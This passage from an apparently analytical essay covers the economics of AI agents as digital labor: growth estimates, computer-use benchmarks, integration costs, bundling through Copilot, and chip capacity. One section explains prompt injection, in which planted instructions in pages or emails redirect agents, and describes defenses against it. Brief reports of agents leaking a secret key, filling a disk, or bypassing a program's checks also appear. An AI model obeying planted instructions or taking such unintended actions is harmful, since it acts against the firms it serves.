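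Barnett thinks the optimistic case is more likely and summarizes it as growth of more than tenfold. Over ten years, a doubling would be about 7 percent growth a year, and a tenfold increase would be more than 25 percent. Barnett considers the calculation conservative in one respect, because the formula leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research. But the choice of σ affects the results far more than anything else in the table, so the case for explosive growth depends on the evidence that σ is high.

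### Is the elasticity really that high?

Barnett's main evidence comes from 2020, when roughly a third of American workers began working from home. Output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have been due to people stopping work altogether. Fitting the formula to American data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt."

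The pandemic can't really identify the elasticity, though. In 2020 most people who moved home kept doing the same tasks, which doesn't show how easily remote tasks can replace in-person ones. The tasks that moved were also the easiest to move, so their success is weak evidence about the rest. Government support kept incomes and spending up at the same time. Barnett acknowledges that official statistics may also have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. Together, these problems mean the figure of 12.9 deserves very little weight.

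Barnett also considers the possibility that output held up because much more than 34 percent of work could have been remote all along, and argues that automation would have a very large effect either way. But the size of the effect would differ a great deal. If half of all work is remote and σ is 0.5, output can at most double, or triple if half of the displaced workers move to other jobs. Those gains would be very large, but well short of tenfold.

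The other evidence for a high σ is indirect. A review of 682 estimates found that the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor usually falls between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for selective publication. Barnett uses this as a proxy for σ because remote jobs tend to require education, but the overlap is only partial. Dingel and Neiman classified just 5 percent of jobs among healthcare practitioners and technicians as possible to do from home, though many of these workers are highly skilled.

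Even if today's elasticity of substitution between remote and on-site labor is measured correctly, it might change after a hundredfold increase in remote labor. Suppose patients consider video consultations and clinic visits equally good. Four hours of video care require three remote hours and one on-site hour, for tasks such as blood tests, while four hours of clinic care require one remote hour and three on-site hours. A practice with 34 remote hours and 66 on-site hours can provide 100 hours of care, 18 by video and 82 in the clinic. If it loses one on-site hour and gains one remote hour, it can still provide 100, so anyone measuring small changes would conclude that the two kinds of labor are perfect substitutes. But once all care has moved to video, the 66 on-site hours can support only 264 hours of care. The practice reaches that limit with about six times its original remote labor,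 and adding agents beyond that point would not increase the amount of care it can provide.

The pessimistic case has problems too. Barnett bases its σ of 0.5 on how people substitute between food and other goods, which is a weak guide to how firms combine labor. If σ were 0.25, output could rise by only about 15 percent before displaced workers found other jobs. But the weight of 0.34 treats all tasks as equally valuable. Using Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent of wages instead would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 1.5 to about 1.85 times current output.

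A gain of between half and double is therefore easier to defend than a tenfold one, though the evidence doesn't rule out a larger or smaller gain. Dingel and Neiman warned against converting their percentages into output, because jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't are likely to depend on each other. The formula also compares the economy before and after automation without accounting for how long the change takes. The elasticity affects speed indirectly, because if it is low, in-person work will soon limit the value of additional agents and firms will have less reason to hurry.

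### From remote work to work that AI does

All of these estimates describe what people can do remotely, and AI can't yet do all of it. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or at least 25 hours each on average, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest success rate rose from 2.5 percent when the test was released to 15.8 percent within a year. Anthropic's November 2026 model announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a score of 41.3 percent.

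Freelance projects are not a representative sample of remote work, so multiplying 41 percent by Barnett's 34 percent, which gives about 14 percent, is a poor way to estimate the share of all tasks AI can do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. Tests on an employer's own work support their caution. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their research organization, and the best two scored 65 percent on average. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the organization's standard for an employee.

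For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), researchers collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks from O*NET and had people with experience of the work rate AI models' output. They first screened out tasks on which a language model would save less than 10 percent of the time, so their success rates apply only to the remaining tasks.

Firms may not hand over all the work that AI can do, and remote work shows how far practice can lag behind what is possible. In 2019 only 7 percent of paid workdays were at home, although Dingel and Neiman estimate, based on the nature of the work, that 37 percent of jobs could be done there. Employers also make different choices about the same work. Barrero and colleagues cite 2022 job advertisements for engineers at car manufacturers, where the share offering some remote work was zero at Tesla, 8 percent at Ford, 23 percent at General Motors and 45 percent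 at Honda.

Early evidence from freelancing, where clients can easily switch suppliers, is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. At least some clients are using AI to attempt bigger projects and still paying people to carry them out.

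## Agents that operate existing software through the screen

Even a job that a person can do entirely at a computer usually requires several programs. A clerk who handles supplier invoices may need email, a PDF reader, a twenty-year-old accounting program, the bank's website and a spreadsheet. These programs often don't exchange data, so the clerk reads a number in one window and types it into another.

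An agent that can't use the screen can move data between programs only after somebody has connected it to each one, normally through an API. Many old programs have no API, and vendors may charge for one or limit what it can do. Even with a usable API, a programmer has to learn how each program labels its data, translate between the labels, and repair the link when either program changes. Twenty programs form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), so firms tend to connect the few pairs with the most traffic and leave the rest to employees.

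A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does, so in principle it can use any program that an employee can. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as an alternative to building a dedicated API integration for every application. OpenAI claims on its *GPT-6 Astra* page for business customers that firms can put the model to work in their existing workflows "from day one." If so, they would avoid much of the integration cost, which is what a firm spends to connect an agent to its software, data, permissions and procedures, not counting the price of the agent.

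### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent repeats the same few steps.

1. The software around the model takes a screenshot, extracts a text list of the buttons and fields on the page, or does both.
2. The model receives this along with its goal and a record of the steps so far, and works out what the screen shows.
3. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain position, typing an amount or pressing Tab.
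4. The surrounding software carries out the action as if it came from an ordinary mouse or keyboard.
5. The program responds, and the agent looks at the screen again.

The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal, needs an answer from the user or runs out of permitted steps.

Suppose an agent has to enter an emailed invoice in the old accounting program. From the first screenshot, it finds the supplier's message in the inbox and opens the attachment. It reads the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the amount, then opens the accounting program's form for new purchases. It types the supplier's name and presses Tab. A box appears with a warning that no such supplier exists. Nobody prepared the agent for this box, but it can read the warning, so it closes the box and searches the supplier list, which contains two companies with nearly the same name. It picks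 the one whose address matches the invoice, fills in the remaining fields and saves. A careful agent then checks that the entry is in the ledger. All this might take 30 passes through the loop, while an API could do the entry in a single call once the invoice data were in the right form.

### Scripts, connectors and screens

Firms could automate this kind of typing long before language models existed. In robotic process automation (RPA), a script replays fixed steps on the screen, such as opening a form, pasting a value into a field and pressing a button. It finds each item by its position or its internal name in the program. The script runs in seconds, costs almost nothing per run and does the same thing every time. But an update that moves a button, or an unexpected warning box, can stop the script or make it put a value in the wrong field. A firm with hundreds of scripts needs people to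 keep repairing them, so RPA works best for stable, high-volume work.

Robotic process automation (RPA) didn't need APIs either, yet it didn't remove integration costs. Firms saved the cost of connecting their programs, but they had to pay to specify every step in advance and keep the scripts working. A computer-use agent avoids much of that scripting and maintenance cost because it interprets each screen afresh. But it is less predictable, because it may find something similar and carry on when it can't find a button, where a script would usually stop.

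Connector standards instead make it easier to connect agents to APIs. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and which OpenAI and Google later adopted. For each piece of software, someone writes a small program called a server, which lists the available actions and the information each one needs in a form that any compatible agent can use. Connecting 5 AI products to 20 programs could otherwise take 100 separate links, but a shared standard reduces the work to writing 20 servers and adding support for the standard to the 5 products. Someone still has to write each server, however, and a server can do little with a program that has no API.

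| Route | Work before first use | Each run | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPA | Specify every step of every task | Takes seconds, costs almost nothing | The layout changes and the script stops or fills the wrong field |
| API or MCP connector | Build a link to each program, if the vendor offers an API | Often takes under a second, costs almost nothing | The vendor changes or withdraws the API |
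| Screen use | Explain the task and give the agent an account | Takes minutes or longer, costs from about a dollar to tens of dollars | The agent misjudges the situation and continues |

Agents are slow to operate software through the screen because every pass through the loop calls the model. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that model calls for planning and reviewing steps took 75 to 94 percent of the total time, and that these calls became slower as a task went on.

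Cost can grow even faster than the number of steps. If each step adds s tokens and the model rereads everything so far at each step, it has read s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n steps. If each screenshot and the text around it take 2,000 tokens, the 30-step invoice task uses 930,000 input tokens, and a task with twice as many steps would use almost four times as many.

Discounts for rereading earlier input make agents much cheaper to run. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) lists the prices of Anthropic's November model as $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million for input stored from an earlier step, and $40 per million output tokens. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, processing the invoice costs about $1, compared with about $7.80 without the discount.

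The three routes also overlap. Alongside GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched ready-made plugins for four business products, including Oracle Analytics and Microsoft's Power BI. The plugins rely on the model's ability to use a browser, but their existence suggests that general skill with screens is not yet the easiest way for an agent to operate every program.

### What the benchmarks measure

*OSWorld* (2024), by Xie and colleagues, is the most widely used test of computer use. It has 369 tasks in common desktop and web programs. According to *AgentStore* (2024), a paper on computer assistants, the OSWorld team wrote some of the tasks and took others from forums, tutorials and guides. A script for each task checks whether the agent succeeded.

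When the OSWorld benchmark came out, people completed 72.36 percent of its tasks and the best agent completed 12.24 percent, according to systems-analysis.ru. The technology site GReverse reports that Anthropic's models rose from 14.9 percent in October 2024 to 28.0 percent in February 2025 and 72.5 percent in February 2026. DevStyler reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored 75.0 percent. By August 2026, the top agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2 percent, and Claude Fable 5, working from the screen alone, had reached 86.0 percent. The benchmark's maintainers corrected tasks and scoring in July 2025, so the earliest and latest scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly account for a rise this large.

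Agents have clearly passed the human baseline, but that baseline is less demanding than it sounds. The people tested failed more than a quarter of the two-minute tasks, a failure rate that employers would not accept for long from a clerk using familiar software.

Other researchers object to the choice of tasks. OSWorld runs mostly on Linux, while most firms use Windows, so *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) offers a Windows alternative. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that every task has a fixed goal and starts from the same state, so a high score doesn't show how an agent would handle a variation. *OS-Marathon* (2026) adds that the short tasks leave out long, repetitive work, where agents could save people a great deal of effort. Entering a month's invoices would be one example.

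*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) answers some of this criticism with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, find receipts in email and charges at the bank, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes the claim, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up.

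Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5 percent on the older test, finished 20.6 percent of these tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. According to Epoch AI, the tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, and the partial score gives credit for those the agent passes, while full completion requires all of them. In XLANG Lab's comparison by task length, no model finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

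In 2024, agents often failed because they couldn't locate the right spot on the screen. XLANG Lab found that agents now handle individual clicks well but forget constraints, miss information that arrives midway through a task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. The agents spent less than 7 percent of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement reports 72.6 percent partial credit on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent partial credit and 41.7 percent full completion, although Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. It also lists an agent from Simular at 73.0 percent partial credit and 28.25 percent full completion. Full completion matters more to an accounts department, because somebody has to find and finish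 whatever the agent left undone.

Scores are also rising on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 percent in OpenAI's September comparison, and its successor scored 51.4 percent in November. Vonk reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the model often works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages at "superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). The benchmark gives this some support, since in simulations the model took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the human median for the full set.

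Agents come closer to matching people on cost. Each attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task, which is also the cost of 1.6 hours of a person's time at $35 an hour. This comparison favors the agent because it leaves out the work of finding and correcting failed attempts. Simular also measured its own product on a benchmark it helped create. Even so, agents may already be close to costing about the same as people for long office tasks.

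An agent can score high on a benchmark of computer use without relying mainly on clicking. XLANG Lab designed its benchmark around graphical interfaces, yet GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, APIs and direct changes to files. This worked well for tasks with structured data and less well when a constraint appeared only on the screen. A firm's old accounting program may not allow these shortcuts, or the firm may forbid them because they bypass the program's checks.

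### Logins, blocked agents and planted instructions

XLANG Lab ran its agents on self-hosted copies of 31 websites, partly to avoid the layout changes and anti-bot measures that agents in a firm have to deal with on real sites.

Agents also need accounts. An agent that borrows an employee's account can do anything the employee can, and the firm's records no longer show which of them did what. If the agent has its own account, someone has to decide what it may open, change and pay for, and the software vendor may charge for an extra user. Many systems also send a login code to the employee's phone, so a person has to be available to pass it on.

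Permissions matter because a capable agent can do damage while trying to help. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing service with a secret key still in it, and another filled the computer's disk with audio files. OpenAI tests its models on business cases selected to provoke mistakes, in which an agent might expose confidential information or delete data. GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4 percent of these cases, compared with 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, but an agent that handles thousands of records a week would still cause some unintended outcomes.

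OpenAI lets firms restrict the model to approved websites and programs and require a person's approval before consequential actions. Access for business customers was off by default at launch. These precautions are sensible, but someone at the firm has to set them up, and the agent has to wait whenever it needs approval.

Outside the firm, website operators have spent years building defenses against automated visitors. They set puzzles meant to be hard for software, limit how fast a visitor can load pages, and look for mouse movements that don't resemble a person's. They built these defenses to stop fraud and mass copying, but the defenses can also block an agent that is booking a hotel for a paying customer. Some operators also have commercial reasons to refuse agents, since a shop that earns money from advertisements gains little from a visitor that ignores them.

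Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity tested whether the law supports such a refusal. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that buys things on Amazon for its user. A March 2026 ruling temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's platform, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it in August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user accesses the site by means of the agent.

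Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Lifting the ban did not end the underlying lawsuit, which was still under way when Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) covered the August decision.

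The ruling that lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping agent makes it harder for Amazon and other websites to use hacking law to keep agents out. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further and concludes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That seems too strong, because the court was judging, early in the case, how likely Amazon was to win. Lifting the ban also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its pages work for agents. Website operators can still try to detect and block agents, and software vendors can prohibit them in contracts with business customers. A firm that depends on an outside website therefore still can't be sure its agent will be able to use it next month.

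Another barrier is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document for an agent to find. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of the screen as one body of input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell legitimate instructions from planted ones. An RPA script is immune because it doesn't interpret what it reads. An agent does, which lets it understand an unexpected warning box but also exposes it to planted text. Connectors don't remove the risk, since data from an API can contain planted text too.

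Developers monitor agents and train models to ignore such text, but a firm can't count on these defenses working every time. It can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do after reading material from outside the firm. Supplier invoices come from outside, and entering them leads to payments, so a cautious firm might reasonably let an agent prepare the payments and have a person release them. This saves some of the clerk's time but doesn't replace the clerk.

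### Which costs remain

An agent that works through the screen mainly saves a firm the cost of connecting its software, which helps most when the volume of work is small. Suppose a connector for an accounting program costs $20,000 to build and makes each entry almost free, while an agent using the screen costs $1 per invoice. The connector pays for itself after about 20,000 invoices, which would take more than eight years at a firm with 200 invoices a month but only one month at a firm with 20,000. Agents can therefore take on the many small tasks that never justified an integration project and that employees still do by hand. This gives digital labor an advantage over earlier office software, though firms will still have good reason to build connectors for high-volume work.

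Most of the other integration costs remain. The accounting program may not show that one supplier's invoices belong to another department's budget, that large amounts need a second signature, or that two suppliers with similar names merged last year. An API would not supply these facts either. An agent with access to the screen can at least look up how colleagues entered earlier invoices, as a new clerk would, and copy the usual treatment. For exceptions, it needs someone to ask, and agents in XLANG Lab's tests often failed to ask at the right moment.

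## Selling AI inside software that firms already own

Before a firm can use an agent, someone there has to approve the vendor, give the agent an account and arrange payment. A firm that already pays Microsoft or Google for email and word processing has done much of this for that vendor. Bundling, or selling a new product as part of one that customers already have, could therefore get agents into firms sooner.

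### What a firm can skip

Suppose an accounts department wants to buy an agent from a start-up the firm has never dealt with. The department head needs a budget. Lawyers negotiate who pays for the agent's mistakes and what the start-up may do with the firm's data. The security team sends a long questionnaire and asks for audit reports. IT staff connect the agent to the company login and decide which files it may open, and the finance department registers the start-up as a new supplier. At a large firm this can take months, and almost anyone involved can stop the purchase.

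| Step | Agent from a new vendor | Agent from the vendor of the firm's office suite |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Negotiate liability, data use and exit terms | Add a product to the existing agreement |
| Security review | Examine the vendor and the agent | Examine the agent |
| User accounts | Connect the agent to the company login | Use the existing connection |
| Data permissions | Decide what the agent may open | Start from what each employee may already open |
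| Billing | Register a supplier and find a budget | Pay through the existing bill |
| Instructing the agent and checking its work | Necessary | Necessary |

On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described agents in its business software that work under the same permissions and audit trails as a human user.

Skipping these steps matters most for small purchases. If reviewing a new vendor takes $15,000 of staff time and the agent costs $30 per person a month, the review costs as much as four years of the agent for a team of ten, but only two weeks for 1,000 people. Bundling lets small teams start using an agent without paying for a new vendor review.

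The existing arrangements may not suit an agent, however. Many firms have folders that any employee could open but nobody ever looked for, and an assistant that searches everything its user can reach may turn up a colleague's salary. Microsoft also found that its customers needed a lot of help. In July, after a year-long trial with 164 customers, it launched a unit of 6,000 engineers and industry specialists who will work inside customers' firms. These firms presumably had contracts and accounts with Microsoft already, so they must need the specialists for other work.

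### Teams and Slack

The usual precedent for bundling is Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and meetings. Firms had to choose and pay separately for Slack, a popular chat service launched in 2014. Microsoft launched Teams in 2017 and included it in its office suites at no extra charge. By the companies' own counts, Slack had 12 million daily users in October 2019 and Teams had 20 million a month later. Teams had overtaken Slack in under three years, before the pandemic moved office meetings online.

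Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020, and the Commission opened an investigation in 2023, according to Channels TV's *Microsoft Avoids EU Antitrust Fine With Teams Commitments*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Microsoft's Teams pledges satisfy EU commission* (2025) reports that Microsoft then changed how it distributed Teams, but the Commission thought the changes insufficient. In June 2024 the Commission told Microsoft its preliminary view that the company had abused a dominant position since at least April 2019 by tying Teams to its other office programs, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*.

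The case ended in September 2025 without a fine. Microsoft agreed to sell its suites without Teams at lower prices (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission approved Microsoft's proposed commitments addressing competition concerns related to Teams*), and the commitments bind the company for up to ten years (ClickOnDetroit, *Microsoft resolves European Union probe into Teams*, 2025). The settlement came about five years after Slack's complaint, longer than ChatGPT had existed. If a similar case over bundled AI took as long, most firms would probably choose a supplier before it ended.

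The Teams case is good evidence that bundling can decide which supplier wins. It is weaker evidence that bundling makes a technology spread faster overall, because some Teams users would otherwise have used Slack, and offices had already learned from Slack what such a program was for. A chat program is also easy for a firm to adopt, since employees write to each other much as they did by email and the program makes no judgments that someone has to check.

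### Who has Copilot, who pays and who uses it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2026 Microsoft made Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks, generally available to Copilot customers. It has since introduced agents that run on their own for long periods.

Microsoft can reach many people through Microsoft 365, which had 470 million paid seats, or single-person subscriptions, in October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). These subscriptions include a basic chatbot, Copilot Chat, but the full Copilot costs extra.

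Far fewer seats have the full version, though the number is rising quickly. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reported 15 million in January among 450 million commercial subscribers, or 3.3 percent. Directions on Microsoft (2026) put the number at 20 million by April and reported that many customers paid 20 to 40 percent less than the list price of $30 a month. Microsoft reported over 30 million in July, about 6 percent of October's total. A single contract can add many seats at once. NHS England, for example, is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

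Paid seats are also becoming a less reliable sign of demand for AI. Microsoft now sells a suite called E7 that combines Copilot with security and management tools, and some firms may want it mainly for those tools. Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) reports that since December firms have been able to buy Copilot without any other Microsoft 365 subscription. Some Copilot seats may therefore belong to firms that don't subscribe to a suite.

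Regular use is the hardest of the three to measure, and Microsoft publishes mostly growth rates. It said in July that the time a customer takes to reach "high usage" had fallen from months to days over the past year. But high usage means more than 80 percent of a customer's users are active each month, and someone who opens Copilot once a month could count as active. Daily users grew more than fivefold in the year to October, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but the company did not say how many there were. Millward (2026) notes in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that it gave no new user numbers for Copilot.

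Broader definitions produce much larger numbers. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) counted 900 million monthly users of any AI feature in its products and 150 million users of its various Copilots. Three months later it had 15 million paid seats for the Copilot in its office suite. Counts of agents can also overstate use, because a registered agent may be idle. Microsoft's registry listed over 50 million agents in October 2026. Customers had used another Microsoft tool to audit 7.6 billion agent activities, or only about 150 per agent if the two counts covered the same agents.

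In January 2025, Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as a $20 add-on to Google Workspace, its office suite, and included it in the business plans. One common plan rose from $12 to $14 per person a month. A firm on such a plan now pays for Gemini whether or not anyone there uses it, so the number of Workspace subscriptions measures Gemini's deployment but not its diffusion.

Operating systems could bring AI to people who have no office suite. Microsoft has introduced a way to run agents on Windows within limits that an employer sets. OpenAI and Anthropic are adopting it for their coding agents, but Microsoft gave no usage figures. Microsoft also promotes computers that can run fairly recent models locally, with no charge for each use. People have to buy new machines to get this, so its spread again depends on how quickly they replace old equipment. In the quarter to September, Microsoft's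 revenue from Windows on new PCs was 27 percent lower than a year earlier, partly because the end of support for Windows 10 had lifted sales in 2025. Apple has distributed its AI features in free updates for Macs and iPhones since 2024, but older devices can't run them.

### An experiment with Copilot at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) provides better evidence on what people do with a bundled assistant. The six-month experiment included 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms and compared those randomly chosen to receive Copilot with those who were not.

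About 80 percent of the workers with access used Copilot, and in the second half of the experiment these users spent about two fewer hours a week on email. Over the whole period, workers with access saved an average of 1.3 of their original 11.7 hours a week. If regular users account for all of that saving, they saved 3.6 hours each. They answered about as many email conversations as before and gained nearly four hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of half an hour or more.

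The rest of the working week barely changed. Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, yet they still averaged about five hours a week in meetings. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a study of 56 firms, Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and a colleague found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. Regular users finished documents written with colleagues about 25 percent faster, but they were not the main authors of more documents than before.

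Dillon and colleagues think coordination is the most likely explanation. A worker can change how she reads her email without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires other people to agree. If so, workers whose close colleagues also had Copilot should have changed their habits more. They found no clear difference, but the test was weak because even in the half of the sample where more close colleagues had Copilot, only 37 percent of them had it on average.

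Workers' average use of Copilot also varied greatly among firms, from 6 percent of weeks at one to 75 percent at another. Having it inside familiar programs evidently did not ensure that people would use it.

Two hours a week is about 5 percent of a full-time job. Twenty workers would together save forty hours, one person's working week, but the firm couldn't cut a job without first redistributing their work. The experiment detected no such redistribution. The workers kept the time they saved, some of which was outside normal hours.

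This is a serious problem for the idea that bundled assistants will gradually turn into digital labor. It is less of a problem for the drop-in remote worker, because the savings from an agent that takes over a whole job would not be scattered among twenty colleagues. The experiment is also old by AI standards. It tested an early assistant that few people on each team had, when almost no firm had a plan for reorganizing work around AI. A trial that gave current agents to entire departments would be far more informative.

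### Price rises, usage charges and seats

Customers do not always welcome a bundle. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to household subscriptions. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Neilson (2025), in *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*, reports that the annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 (46 percent) for one person and from A$139 to A$179 (29 percent) for a family. The maximum penalty may be A$50 million or three times Microsoft's benefit, according to JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025).

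Whatever the court decides, revenue from a forced upgrade is poor evidence that people want AI. Microsoft's revenue from household subscriptions grew by 24 percent in the quarter to June 2026, mainly because each subscriber paid more. Growth slowed to 17 percent in the next quarter as the year-earlier figures began to include the price rise.

AI also costs more to give away than Teams did. An additional chat user costs the vendor very little, but every request to an AI model uses computing power. In November Microsoft began limiting Copilot Chat for people without a paid Copilot license (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*). Administrators can neither see nor adjust the limits. For Copilot's small-business customers, the subscription covers everyday AI use, but long agent tasks can cost extra (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption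 Billing By Default For Copilot Business*).

Microsoft planned to turn on these charges by default for small businesses on November 2. It moved the date to December 1, then announced another delay after feedback from the companies that sell and manage its software. Those companies will be able to set a customer's spending limit to zero. Employees would then keep the assistant but lose the long agent tasks that cost extra, which are the most like digital labor. Someone at the firm would again have to approve a budget for those tasks.

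A vendor that charges for each employee can earn more by replacing employees if it can charge enough for the agents that do their work. If a firm pays $80 a month for a clerk's suite and Copilot, Microsoft loses that $80 when an agent takes the clerk's job. But if the clerk cost the firm $4,000 a month, the firm might gladly pay $1,000 a month for an agent that did the same work. Microsoft would then earn far more than before, unless computing costs used up the difference. The vendor therefore has a reason not to replace employees only while agents can't do the whole job, or while competition keeps the price of agents close to the cost of running them.

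Microsoft is already moving toward charging for use as well as per seat. The number of Copilot customers paying for use grew by more than 75 percent in the quarter to September. On a call with investors, chief financial officer Amy Hood said she expects office customers to accept these charges more slowly than programmers have. Chief executive Satya Nadella said on the call that selling AI to large numbers of businesses is "a decade-long thing."

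## Computing power and the number of AI workers it can support

A factory that adopted electricity had to buy motors, but a firm that rents an AI agent doesn't have to buy the hardware that runs it. The supplier still has to provide that hardware, just as electrification required someone to build power stations. Agents run on specialized chips, which need memory, data center buildings and a great deal of electricity. How much this slows the spread of digital labor depends on how many agents the existing chips can run and how fast suppliers can add more chips.

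### What one chip can do

The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can support is

W = N × r × u / w

N is the number of chips, r is the number of tokens each chip generates per second, and u is the share of the time the chips are in use. w is the number of tokens needed to do the work of a person's eight-hour day, divided by the 86,400 seconds in a full day because chips can also run at night.

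Analysts know N fairly well. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The value of r is harder to estimate because it depends on the model and its context, the amount of text it has to take into account. Epoch AI calculated r for Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model.

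A model first reads its whole input at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must fetch from memory about 500 gigabytes of weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the KV cache, which stores data about all the earlier text. For a rack of 72 chips serving B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds and the memory traffic about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the batch takes as long as the slower one.

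With 10 requests, the batch takes 874 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent fetching weights, and the rack generates about 11,000 tokens per second. With 869 requests, the same fetches serve all of them, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens per second. After comparing its model with real tests, Epoch AI lowered the estimate for a full rack to 400,000 tokens per second, or about 5,600 per chip. A firm that kept a rack for a single agent would waste nearly all of its capacity, which is one reason to expect firms to rent agents from large suppliers.

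Long contexts sharply reduce the number of tokens chips can generate per second, because each request requires more arithmetic and more stored data to fetch. Epoch AI estimates that all 3.4 million chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Agents tend to have long contexts. In the coding and office sessions of one industry benchmark, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th (NVIDIA, 2026).

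New hardware can generate many more tokens from the same amount of power. In tests of the later Kimi K3 on that benchmark, each user had to receive at least 50 tokens per second. A system of 48 GB300 chips (a version of Blackwell) generated 2,210 tokens per second, or 46 per chip, while Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips generated about 1,300 each. The Vera Rubin chips also drew two and a half times as much power, so the gain per kilowatt was about elevenfold. At that speed, the older system handled only one request per chip, so it gained little from processing requests together. The gap would probably be smaller for customers who can wait longer for an answer.

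### How many tokens make a day's work

The least certain term is w. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* assumes that a person gets through 100 tokens a minute, which is 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and 12 million in a 2,000-hour year. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens a day.

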